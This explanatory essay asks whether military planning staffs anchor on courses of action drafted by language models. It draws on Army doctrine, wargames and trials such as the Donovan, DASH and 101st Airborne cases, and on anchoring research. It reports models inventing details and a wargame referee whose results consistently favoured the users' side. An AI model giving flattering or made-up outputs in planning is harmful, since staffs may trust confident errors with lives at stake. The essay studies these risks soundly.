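# Anchoring on AI-Proposed Courses of Action in Military Planning

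## What is a course of action, and why does a planning staff prepare several?

A course of action (COA) is one possible way for a military force to accomplish its mission, described in enough detail to test and compare with others. Before a large operation, the commander's staff (the officers who handle intelligence, maneuver, artillery, supply and so on) normally develops two or three COAs, tests each against an imagined enemy, and recommends one to the commander, who then chooses.

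Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft a course of action (COA) in seconds. Psychologists have long known about anchoring, the tendency of a number or proposal seen early to pull people's final judgment towards it. The worry is that a staff that starts from a model's draft will spend the rest of the day discussing variations on it. How serious this is depends partly on what the staff would otherwise have done, which armies have documented in some detail.

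### Seven steps to a river crossing

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process (MDMP), which has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis (usually a wargame), COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. Joint headquarters, which command forces from more than one service, use the joint planning process. Its seven steps, as listed in a Department of Defense planning handbook, match the Army's almost one for one.

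Suppose a brigade with nine combat companies is ordered to seize a river crossing within 48 hours so that the rest of its division can drive through. Two enemy companies hold the far bank at a highway bridge by a small town, and a third is in reserve behind them. Six kilometers downstream, the banks are low enough for boats and a floating bridge, and only a few sentries watch the water. The brigade's staff follows the planning procedure in the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook for military staffs.

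The staff first divides up the time. As a rule the commander leaves at least two-thirds of it to subordinate units, because battalions and companies have to plan, rehearse and move too. That gives the brigade staff 16 of the 48 hours. By the Army's rule of thumb, about five of those go to receiving and analyzing the mission, three to developing COAs, five to analyzing, comparing and approving them, and the last three to writing the order.

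Mission analysis comes before any COA exists. The staff reads the higher headquarters' order for its stated and implied tasks and lists constraints, facts and assumptions, while the intelligence officer estimates what the enemy will probably do and which enemy action would do the most harm. The staff also checks whether the unit has the means to carry out the mission. In the U.S. Army's own example, a unit ordered to cross a river without bridging equipment should ask its higher headquarters for equipment or a different mission. Mission analysis produces a problem statement, a mission statement, an enemy estimate and the criteria the staff will later use to compare its options. To reduce bias, the Army wants those criteria settled now, before anyone has a plan to defend. It also wants them to be measurable. Our brigade picks casualties, hours until the first tank company is across, and the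 number of places where vehicles can cross by nightfall. The commander then gives planning guidance, which can name COAs for the staff to consider and rule out others.

In COA development, the staff draws the terrain and the enemy, decides which action will accomplish the mission, and assigns forces to that action first. The Army's historical planning minimum for a deliberate attack is three attackers to one defender, so attacking two enemy companies at the bridge requires six of the brigade's nine companies. In COA 1, six companies assault the bridge with heavy artillery support and three stay in reserve. In COA 2, three companies create a noisy diversion at the bridge while six cross downstream at night and take it from behind. The staff records each COA as a sketch and a written statement of who does what, when, where and why.

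The wargame runs in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with the intelligence officer playing the enemy and trying to win. If the enemy reserve heads for the downstream site when only two of the six companies are across, the staff might respond by keeping artillery ready for the one road the reserve can use. They would record this as a decision the commander may have to make, along with the signs that should trigger it. The wargame produces an improved COA, a timetable that coordinates the units' actions, a list of decision points and a record of strengths and weaknesses.

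The U.S. Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions in a wargame, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each turn after that. Wargaming three turns of one COA therefore takes at least two hours, so two COAs use up nearly all of the brigade's five hours and leave no time for a third.

The rules of the wargame forbid comparing COAs until it is over. The staff then fills in a decision matrix, with COAs along one side and criteria along the other. COA 1 is faster. COA 2 causes fewer casualties and leaves two crossings, the floating bridge and the captured one. On each criterion, the better COA gets one point and the worse gets two, and the lower total wins. COA 2 therefore wins by four to five. If the weight on speed is tripled, however, COA 1 wins by seven to eight. Anyone who already had a favorite could make it win by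 adjusting the weights at this stage, which is a good reason to agree on them at mission analysis. The commander decides at the approval step, and during orders production the staff turns the decision into instructions for the battalions.

### Why the options should differ in kind

A COA must pass five tests, called screening criteria, before the staff wargames it. The U.S. Army phrases them as questions, and the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists the same five.

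- Feasible: can the force do it with the resources it has? A plan that needs two floating bridges fails if the brigade owns one.
- Acceptable: is it worth the cost or risk?
- Suitable: does it solve the problem, legally and ethically? Shelling the bridge into the river might kill the defenders, but the division still couldn't cross.
- Distinguishable: does it differ significantly from the other solutions?
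- Complete: does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish? A plan that stops when the first platoon reaches the far bank does not.

Four of these apply to a COA on its own, but distinguishability depends on how it compares with the others. The first COA the staff writes therefore passes automatically. What counts as "significantly" different is also left to judgment.

Suppose the brigade adds a COA 3, the same assault at the bridge with a different battalion in the lead. It shares every important assumption with COA 1, including that the bridge will still be standing. If the enemy blows the bridge, both plans fail, while COA 2 still gets the brigade across. This is one practical reason to prepare options that differ in kind.

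The other reason is to compare the likely casualties and delays of each COA. The U.S. Army distinguishes judging a plan against a benchmark, which shows whether it is good, from judging it against other plans, which shows whether it is better. A staff with one COA can do only the first. It can estimate that the assault at the bridge will result in 150 casualties and decide that this is tolerable, but it can't find out that going downstream would have resulted in 90 and taken four hours longer. The commander should be deciding whether fewer casualties are worth the extra time.

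A staff that wants several COAs can either assign each one to a separate team, which is quicker, or work through them all together. The Army counts it as a drawback that separate teams don't know what the others are doing, but for someone worried about anchoring, this is the main advantage of using them.

Real staffs often fall short of this. They can meet the required number with a throwaway COA, one that nobody means as a serious rival, and they also skip steps. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on planning for large-scale combat operations, calls the MDMP the primary planning process for a division, the level above a brigade. Yet Harrell reports that the Army's own observers at division exercises typically see plans go from COA development to targeting with no COA analysis. The fair baseline for judging AI-assisted planning is therefore a tired staff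 doing part of the process, not the full process in the handbook.

### The directed COA

When time is extremely limited, doctrine allows a commander to skip the comparison and order the staff to develop only one COA, called a "directed COA". The staff then aims for an acceptable plan that meets the mission in time, rather than the best available plan. This saves more time than any other shortcut the U.S. Army lists, but the Army tells commanders to reserve it for severe time shortages.

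If the river brigade had 12 hours instead of 48, its staff would have four of those hours for planning. They would have perhaps 40 minutes to develop courses of action (COAs), and less than an hour and a half for analysis, comparison and approval together. That is too little time to wargame even one COA over three turns.

The commander's experience takes the place of the comparison. The COA is often intuitive. A few key officers help build it, the commander wargames it mentally, and the staff refines it and adds branches, which are prepared variations in case events go differently. The staff does not need evaluation criteria, because the Army requires them only when there is more than one COA to evaluate. A hurried staff that adopts a model's first draft also ends up with a single plan and nothing to compare it with, but in that case no commander ordered the shortcut or used their own judgment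 to produce the plan.

### What a language model does when a staff asks it for a COA

A language model takes the text the staff supplies, such as the higher order, the enemy estimate and perhaps some doctrine, and writes a continuation one word fragment at a time. Each fragment is a likely successor to everything before it, given the model's training text. Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can connect them to other software, such as a route planner or a force-ratio calculator. The result can be quite good, and it looks finished, with a task and purpose for every unit, when the staff may have only a blank map. If an officer asks for three COAs in a single request, the model writes the second with the first already in its input, so the three are not independent attempts.

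Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a more elaborate design in which a language model interprets the higher headquarters' plan during mission analysis, other software combines data on terrain and enemy, and wargaming models suited to each level of command support COA development. They also point out that most technical details and test results of such systems are secret. Descriptions from defense ministries and vendors are therefore often hard to verify.

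COA-GPT, an experimental platform from the Army Research Laboratory, is the closest public match to an AI that drafts COAs for an Army staff. Soldiers tried it in July 2026 at Project Convergence, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. Leaders can direct it by drawing on a shared map. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the purpose is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The announcement gives no results on plan quality, and it lists how generative AI changes planning staffs' responsibilities as future work.

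Other tools already in service include GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial models. An analysis from Fudan University, citing a Pentagon release of January 2026, describes it as department-wide access to frontier models on secure networks. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, report that the department added a military version of ChatGPT in August for document-heavy planning and logistics work. Any staff officer with an account can presumably paste in an order and ask for a COA, whether or not the unit has a policy on this.

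Maven Smart System is an intelligence and targeting platform built on Palantir software. Anthropic's model Claude has been used in it to help analyze intelligence and prioritize potential targets, according to Park and colleagues. In March 2026, the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to remove restrictions on the use of its models. SOFX's *Pentagon signs AI deals with eight tech giants for classified military networks* reports that the Pentagon then left Anthropic out of new agreements with other firms.

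The newest of these is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on June 25, 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). In the release, the department stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Most of the release concerns targeting, so an "option" here may often be a target and a way to hit it, which is much less than a brigade's plan for a river. But department officials also expect the agents to support operational planning, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news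 outlet. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

Some units set stricter limits on AI than the Pentagon does. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe a brigade staff that used AI tools through much of the military decision-making process but still built its courses of action by hand.

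A promise that humans will decide covers the approval of a COA, but not where the options came from. The river brigade, for example, has three hours to develop COAs after mission analysis. An officer asks a model for one and gets a neat plan for an assault at the bridge. The staff improves it, adds a second COA because the commander expects two, wargames both and fills in the matrix. The staff has followed every step, and a human makes the choice. But the second COA may be another assault at the bridge, and perhaps nobody seriously considered the low banks downstream. When a model supplies the first option, the staff may therefore not be comparing real alternatives.

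## What has been seen when staffs plan with language models?

The most direct evidence comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. The players were taking a course on theater armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region, and their scenario concerned US Army Pacific. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

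The organizers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, which had done badly at planning tasks in a weeklong War College game in May. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that it guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and lost track of earlier work unless someone managed its memory.

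*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that when the rules were loosened early in the July game, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions. The recommendation didn't account for resource limits, but it looked sound and the team went with it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realized they didn't have the resources to make the plan work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judged that the recommendation had anchored the team, delayed the correction and nearly made the team lose the game.

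Their account is one paragraph in a longer argument against handing planning over to machines. They don't report the team's size, what the plan contained, or whether the players had written down their own ideas before turning to Donovan. The team was also doing operational design, the conceptual work of framing a problem and sketching an approach to it, so the recommendation may have been less specific than a COA.

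The remark about the machine is better evidence of automation bias than of anchoring. An officer anchored on a plan keeps trying to repair it, perhaps by asking for more ships, no matter who drafted it. This officer vouched for the plan because of where it came from. Wilcox and Metcalf see both biases in the episode, and they may be right, but the remedies differ. Hiding the source of a draft might reduce automation bias but would do little about anchoring.

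Showing that Donovan's draft anchored the team would require a comparison with teams that had the same problem but a different draft or none. If the final plans of teams that saw Donovan's draft were much closer to it than the other teams' plans were, the draft was probably the reason. Wilcox and Metcalf report no such comparison, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. Staffs without AI also overlook shortages and cling to bad plans, and half an hour may be a quick recovery. Wilcox and Metcalf also describe a July 1 exercise in which Army strategists ended up with a far less aggressive policy than the one the model first recommended, so staffs do not always keep a model's first proposal.

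In the other cases, nobody measured how close the final plan stayed to the AI's plan. Some of these cases compare work done with and without AI, but the people running them measured speed or success instead.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is now several generations old. A current model with a calculator and a list of available ships would probably make Donovan's mistake less often. But if a model is right nineteen times out of twenty, the officer's reply, "the machine said it was okay," becomes a better argument than it was in 2025, and the one wrong plan may get less scrutiny.

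Anchoring is only one possible outcome when a staff has a model available. The staff may instead neglect the model, by never asking for a draft or by ignoring the one it gets. Or it may adopt a draft because the draft is good, which is justified acceptance. Anchoring and justified acceptance both produce a plan close to the draft, so the final plan alone isn't enough to tell them apart. They differ in whether the staff would have dropped the draft if it had been worse. By that test, the War College team seems to have been anchored for about half an hour.

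### Neglect

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, the difficulty was getting people to use the model at all. The college ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year, and in four of them a small number of students had access to a language model tool. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a teacher at the college and a graduate, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in the later steps, which include developing and comparing COAs. Those who kept using it rated its later answers more highly, perhaps because they were the ones who had learned to use it.

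Chapa and Cantu give several reasons for the drop. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own professional field, where the tool often gave those who consulted it information they already had. Students with a question tended to ask each other. Many started out eager but got frustrated because they had little experience with such tools and couldn't get useful products out of this one.

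The students' declining use of the tool is somewhat reassuring, because nobody can anchor on a draft they never request. Chapa and Cantu publish no usage figures, so it is hard to judge how steep the decline was. Use also varied with the task. An Army artillery officer told them that he was much more eager to use the tool when the exercise put him in an unfamiliar job, such as planning supply or information operations. That makes sense, but it means that people rely on the model most where they are least able to check it. An artillery officer filling in for the logistics officer might not notice that a plan for the river crossing was one floating bridge short, an error that a logistics officer would catch.

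The finding that experts got little from the tool is probably the most outdated, because it rests on models from 2024 and early 2025. A specialist might well learn more from a current one. Chapa and Cantu also see neglect of the tool as a problem, and they want planning teams to bring in AI output at fixed checkpoints, including COA comparison, and compare it with their own analysis. A staff that followed this advice would lose whatever protection against anchoring neglect had given it, though it would still have its own analysis to compare with the AI's.

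A British laboratory experiment with quantitative results also found that people made little use of an AI assistant. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by employees of CAE, a company that makes simulators, along with one researcher at Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The participants were ten CAE employees with no military experience. Each had to protect a simulated site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle.

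Every participant played four rounds. Two were easy, with five threats arriving one after another over ten minutes. The other two were hard, with fourteen threats that could overlap. The assistant was available in one easy round and one hard round. It ran on three OpenAI models. The first, o1, wrote a plan for the whole scenario, but participants never saw this plan. A lighter model, o1-mini, used it to suggest the next step, such as sending the guard to help a lost civilian. GPT-4o answered questions.

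Participants asked the assistant roughly one substantive question per round and gave about four yes-or-no replies, but an eye tracker showed that they spent around a fifth of their time looking at its window and correspondingly less watching the site. In the hard rounds, they investigated 84% of the threats (roughly twelve) without the assistant and 67% (roughly nine) with it. They resolved about the same share, 42% without it and 41% with it. They also trusted the assistant less in the hard round than in the easy one.

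Price and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple for anyone to need advice, since most threats called for sending the right unit and leaving it there. But they did not measure how often people followed the suggestions, so participants may have ignored them, or followed them and gained nothing. The experiment had a proper comparison without AI, but it can't detect anchoring because the outcome it measured was threats dealt with.

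Little of this applies to a brigade staff, which has trained people, hours to work in and a whole plan to produce. The models are also old. The assistant made up a main entrance on the side of the site where there was water, and it described a second armed unit as available when none existed. A current model would probably make fewer such errors. The demand on users' attention may outlast them, since a window full of text takes time to read however good it is.

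### A brigade that wrote its own COAs

The 101st Airborne brigade built its COAs by hand during an April 2026 rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force. The staff produced three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours.

According to the Modern War Institute account by three officers, the plans officer worked out each concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer. For one defensive operation, the plans officer then put on a headset and talked through the whole scheme for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and artillery officers added detail. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. The brigade's executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack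 broke through half an hour early.

The brigade's leaders give different reasons for keeping AI out of COA development. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a technical reason. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* quotes him as saying that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The three staff officers object on principle. During COA development, a headquarters decides which action is decisive and how much risk to run, and they think the people who will answer for those decisions should make them. Bell's objection would no longer apply if models became good at terrain, and some of it may have stopped applying since April, but the staff officers' objection would apply however much models improved.

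Neither objection is about anchoring, but the arrangement guards against it because the staff has a plan before the model gets involved, so the model can't supply the first option. However, the staff had already seen AI-written text, because AI tools drafted parts of the mission analysis. A project described in Small Wars Journal went further and had software agents propose the criteria for evaluating COAs.

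Writing the plan themselves probably also helped the officers catch mistakes. The AI tools wrote clean, confident prose, but it contained wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures (the lines and areas on a map that coordinate units), and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught the errors, and the officers credit training and discipline for that, but errors in a draft are also easier to spot when you already know the plan. The War College team, by contrast, had asked Donovan for the solution itself.

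Nobody asked a model for a COA during the rotation, so it can't show how this staff would have treated one. It is not evidence of anchoring or acceptance, and not asking was a deliberate rule rather than neglect. The rotation does suggest that a staff can get much of the speed without having the model propose COAs. Bell says the time saved went into wargaming, a step that Harrell's Army observers typically see divisions skip. However, these are the brigade's own accounts of its success, and there was no similar brigade planning by hand for comparison.

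### When the machine's option is the better one

The case for letting machines draft COAs rests largely on an Air Force trial in Las Vegas in September 2025. The Shadow Operations Center at Nellis Air Force Base hosted the trial, the third in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Six companies and one in-house team brought software, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been hit, and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

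Henley gives the Air Force's own account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes to generate COAs, and evaluators rated 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%. If these figures are taken at face value, an operator who accepted that tool's options without checking them would have had viable, tactically valid options about twice as often as one who worked alone. Counting every resemblance to the machine's plan as anchoring would therefore mean classifying the more successful operator as biased.

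The comparison favors the machine, though. The 97% is for one of several tools, and Henley gives no figure for the others. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the best tool had put a lot of work into the data beforehand, reformatting every spreadsheet and translating the written documents. The human planners had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, and the organizers deliberately kept them under stress. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare.

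So the 48% figure does not represent a practiced staff on familiar ground, and an officer who pastes an order into a chat window should not expect 97%. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. He also noted that generating COAs is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

It isn't clear that the best tool was a language model. Henley mentions the risk of hallucinations, particularly from language models that may not know military jargon, so some of the teams presumably used them. But Henley never describes the winning tool, and the Air Force did not name the companies. The preparation weakly suggests a conventional optimization program, which can't read narrative documents until someone has turned them into data, whereas a language model can. But careful preparation helps language models too. The 97%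 figure is good evidence that some software can generate workable air plans, but it is doubtful evidence about language models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

The rating also doesn't measure whether the options differ from each other, which matters a great deal for anchoring. Ten workable variations on one airstrike would score 100%. Richards and Arrington explain "viable and tactically valid" as, roughly, whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is close to the Army's test of feasibility.

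The software did less well in DASH 2, an earlier trial in the series that summer, where the task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. It generated ten COAs in about eight seconds, while human crews needed 16 minutes for three. But according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), some of the software's COAs would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather. A crew working from a list of ten neat options could easily miss such a mistake.

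DASH 2 compared human-only teams with teams that had the software, which is part of what a test of anchoring needs. Officials gave reporters results on speed, the number of options and their viability, but not on whether the teams with software ever chose an option that wasn't on the machine's list.

Neither trial observed justified acceptance directly. The September trial shows that acceptance could have been justified, at least for an overloaded crew using the best tool. The closest thing to a description of how people used the output comes from First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who arrived skeptical and told the Air Force that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Finishing such a plan may save a planner a lot of time, but it could also lead a staff to produce a well-made plan for an assault at the bridge without ever looking downstream.

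### Staffs that argued with the model

Students at the Army's Command and General Staff College have used language models later in the process, to test COAs. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a wargame of two COAs in which a model comparable to GPT-4.1, released in 2025, acted as referee. Staff members told it what their forces were doing, and it worked out the enemy's reaction and the losses on each side.

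They had reason to be wary of it. When they described every friendly action in detail, the results consistently favored their own side, and they often had to correct those results. A shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks gave more realistic outcomes.

In the third turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. In the model's output, the battalion kept 75% of its combat power and the enemy was cut to 40%. The staff thought this far too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation cited the full air and artillery support stated in the inputs. The staff had unknowingly assumed that this support would have only a marginal effect. When they reran the turn with weaker support, the battalion kept 65% of its strength with marginal artillery, 70% with marginal close air support, and 55% with both marginal.

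Of these cases, this is the best example of people checking a machine's output before accepting it. The staff doubted the number, found out what it depended on, and discovered their own mistake. But the article goes too far in concluding that the reruns proved the model's logic sound. Less support led to heavier losses in the reruns, which shows that the model was consistent, but they can't show that 75% was right because the same model produced all four numbers. The staff also moved toward the model's figure after reading a fluent explanation of it. Their acceptance may have been justified, or the explanation may simply have been persuasive.

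Another group at the college had no intelligence officer and used Claude in an exercise to work out which of five COAs the enemy was following. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) reports that the group gave Claude 40 pieces of incoming information and told it to cite its sources and to stop and ask when something was unclear. About every ten turns, Claude produced a running tracker for the students to debate. The students considered some enemy bridging equipment a stronger sign of a major attack than Claude did. They let Claude continue with its own assessment as a standing second opinion instead of correcting its weighting.

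On that point, at least, the students were neither anchored nor neglectful. Noll was one of the students, though, and the account does not record how often they changed their minds or whether they or Claude were right about the bridges.

Challenging a model's output takes time, and models can produce a lot of it. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an Army staff exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with a model, after rarely exceeding three in earlier years. The staff fed the model's summaries back into it, and by the third day it was forecasting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days out. The staff used these forecasts in planning future operations. A staff that doesn't have time to wargame a second COA is unlikely to check 20 pages line by line.

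The students with Claude had an easier job in one respect, because the exercise gave them the five enemy COAs at the start. Claude could influence which of the five they believed in, but not which COAs were on the list. A staff that asks a model for its first COA starts without such a list, so the model could also influence which options the staff considers.

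## What is anchoring, and does it extend from numbers to plans?

Most of the evidence on anchoring comes from people guessing numbers they don't know. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described the best-known experiment. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

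The participants had watched the wheel spin, so they had good reason to ignore the number, and any movement toward it was a mistake. It is harder to judge whether moving toward a language model's draft plan is a mistake, because the draft usually contains information about the problem.

Anchors can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there. A military staff planning without AI can also get stuck near its own first rough calculation.

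The usual measure of the effect is the anchoring index, the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. For the United Nations question it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 36%. An index of zero means the anchors made no difference, and 100% means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made the anchors comparably extreme across questions by setting them at the 15th and 85th percentiles of answers from a group that saw no anchors. The index needs at least two groups with different anchors, so nobody can calculate it for a single staff that read a single draft.

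The basic effect has held up well. The Many Labs project, which retested 13 psychological effects with 36 groups of participants, found large anchoring effects on all four estimation questions it used. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, also found a large effect when they asked 180 people to estimate the lengths of rivers. Each question came with a hint that the true length was above or below a figure that was half or twice the real length. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometers longer after the high figures than after the low ones.

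The anchoring effect depended on how people answered. Results were mixed when Röseler and colleagues had participants mark distances between cities on a visual scale, and anchoring disappeared when participants only had to choose between two answers. A staff that draws arrows on a map or picks one of two COAs isn't typing in a number either, so the classic results may not carry over.

### What each explanation predicts for a staff

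Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. In a later version of this account, people adjust in small steps, check whether each value is plausible, and stop at the first one that is, which is the plausible value nearest the anchor.

A staff that worked this way would start with the model's plan to assault at the bridge, fix whatever fails one of the five screening tests, and stop as soon as the plan passes. If the draft sends four companies against the two enemy companies at the bridge, the staff raises the number to six and stops there. A staff with more time should also end up further from the draft.

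In four preregistered experiments with 898 people, Röseler and colleagues found that those with less time did not stay closer to the anchors. In the river experiment, the time limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124, but people under it reported feeling hardly more hurried than the others, so the time pressure may have been mild. However, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 study by Rastogi and others found more anchoring in work with an AI when people had less time to decide. It is therefore still unclear whether a brigade staff with 40 minutes would anchor more than one with three hours.

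*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) points out another problem with the adjustment account: it makes sense only if the anchor is implausible, since otherwise people have no reason to adjust away from it. But plausible anchors also influence judgments. A competent draft from a current model will often be plausible at first reading, so the account is least useful for the drafts a staff is most likely to get.

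Strack and Mussweiler's own explanation is selective accessibility. To decide whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller than 150 meters, you imagine a gate that tall and look for facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when you estimate the height. They tested this on 32 students in Würzburg, who compared a dimension of the gate or of Cologne Cathedral with a high or low number that the instructions described as random. Half then estimated the same dimension, and the others estimated a different one, such as the gate's width after a question about its height.

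The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates were 1.75 standard deviations apart when the anchor and the estimate concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when the dimensions differed. If the number alone had caused the effect, switching from height to width should have made no difference.

This account is the most worrying for a planning staff because it doesn't require the proposal to be a number. An officer who asks "could we take the bridge by assault?" will think of the paved road, the good firing positions on the near bank and the thin enemy line. Those points may all be true, and they will still be fresh in the officer's mind when the staff writes its next COA, even if the staff has thrown the draft away. Nobody will have spent that time considering a crossing by boat.

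The evidence for selective accessibility has weakened. The experiment was very small, with 32 students in four groups. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, to replicate another study of the theory. The attempt failed. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

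The newest of the main explanations, from Frederick and Mochon, is that an anchor changes how people use the scale but not how they picture the thing they are judging. If the draft lists 400 casualties, 150 starts to seem low, so an officer who imagines the same battle as before writes down a higher figure. If so, the draft's numbers should stop affecting estimates once the staff has discussed other casualty figures, and they should never affect where the brigade crosses.

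Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested whether an anchor's effect is that brief. In Prague, 512 people compared the sizes of 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with random numbers from a kind of slot machine. They estimated the sizes only after making all the comparisons, so twelve other questions in meters came between each anchor and its estimate. Moving the anchor from 1 to 1,000 still raised the average estimate by 234 meters, an index of about 23%. The number people had considered just before answering had little effect. Bahník acknowledges that participants may have recalled their anchors. Either way, an hour of discussing other figures probably won't stop a draft's figures from influencing a staff's estimates.

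All three explanations are therefore in doubt, although Röseler and colleagues still think some improved form of adjustment is the most promising. This makes it harder to design a staff procedure. Extra planning time is a good remedy if people adjust too little, and listing reasons the draft might fail is a good one if they recall too selectively, but neither remedy has a secure theory behind it.

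### Estate agents and judges

Unlike staff officers, the participants in most of these experiments were not professionals working on familiar problems. The classic study of professionals is by Northcraft and Neale (1987), which Plous describes in a textbook chapter, *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent twenty minutes looking around a house for sale. Each had a ten-page packet with everything agents normally use to value a property, including recent sales nearby. The packets were identical except for the listing price.

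One of the two houses had an official appraisal of $135,000. The agents' average valuations of it were:

| Listing price in the packet | Average valuation |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

Between the lowest and highest listing price, the anchoring index is 14,550 / 30,000, or just under half. But nearly all of the difference comes from the lowest price. Between $129,900 and $149,900, the valuations rose by less than $2,000, an index of about 10%. The agents resisted the high prices much better than the low one, so the overall index is too simple a summary of how experts respond to anchors. A later study of agents, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an index of 67%.

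Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. Some may have been reluctant to admit using it, but Plous thinks that many were unaware of its influence. If so, asking a staff afterward whether the model's draft affected its plan won't provide much evidence either way.

Judges work under conditions closer to a planning staff's, with a thick file, an hour to decide and a proposal from one party. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, opens with a judge considering the sentence for a rape over lunch, after the prosecutor has demanded 34 months. A prosecutor's demand might reasonably influence a judge, since prosecutors know something about sentencing. In 2006, the same three psychologists tested whether a random demand would also influence sentences. They had German legal professionals read a shoplifting case and roll a pair of dice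 to produce the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to total three or nine. Those who rolled a nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three gave about five.

The example nearest to a military estimate is Plous's survey of more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. Some first said whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. Their own estimates were then closer to those figures than the estimates of people who saw none. Familiarity with nuclear issues and concern about nuclear war did not seem to change this effect.

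Anchoring probably has a limit. Strack and Mussweiler argued that people who believe they already know the answer should be immune, but noted that nobody had tested this. An engineer officer who has built the same floating bridge thirty times would be one such person.

### How far people move toward advice

In another line of research, participants make their own estimate before they see an adviser's, then give a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the adviser's that the participant moves, or (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

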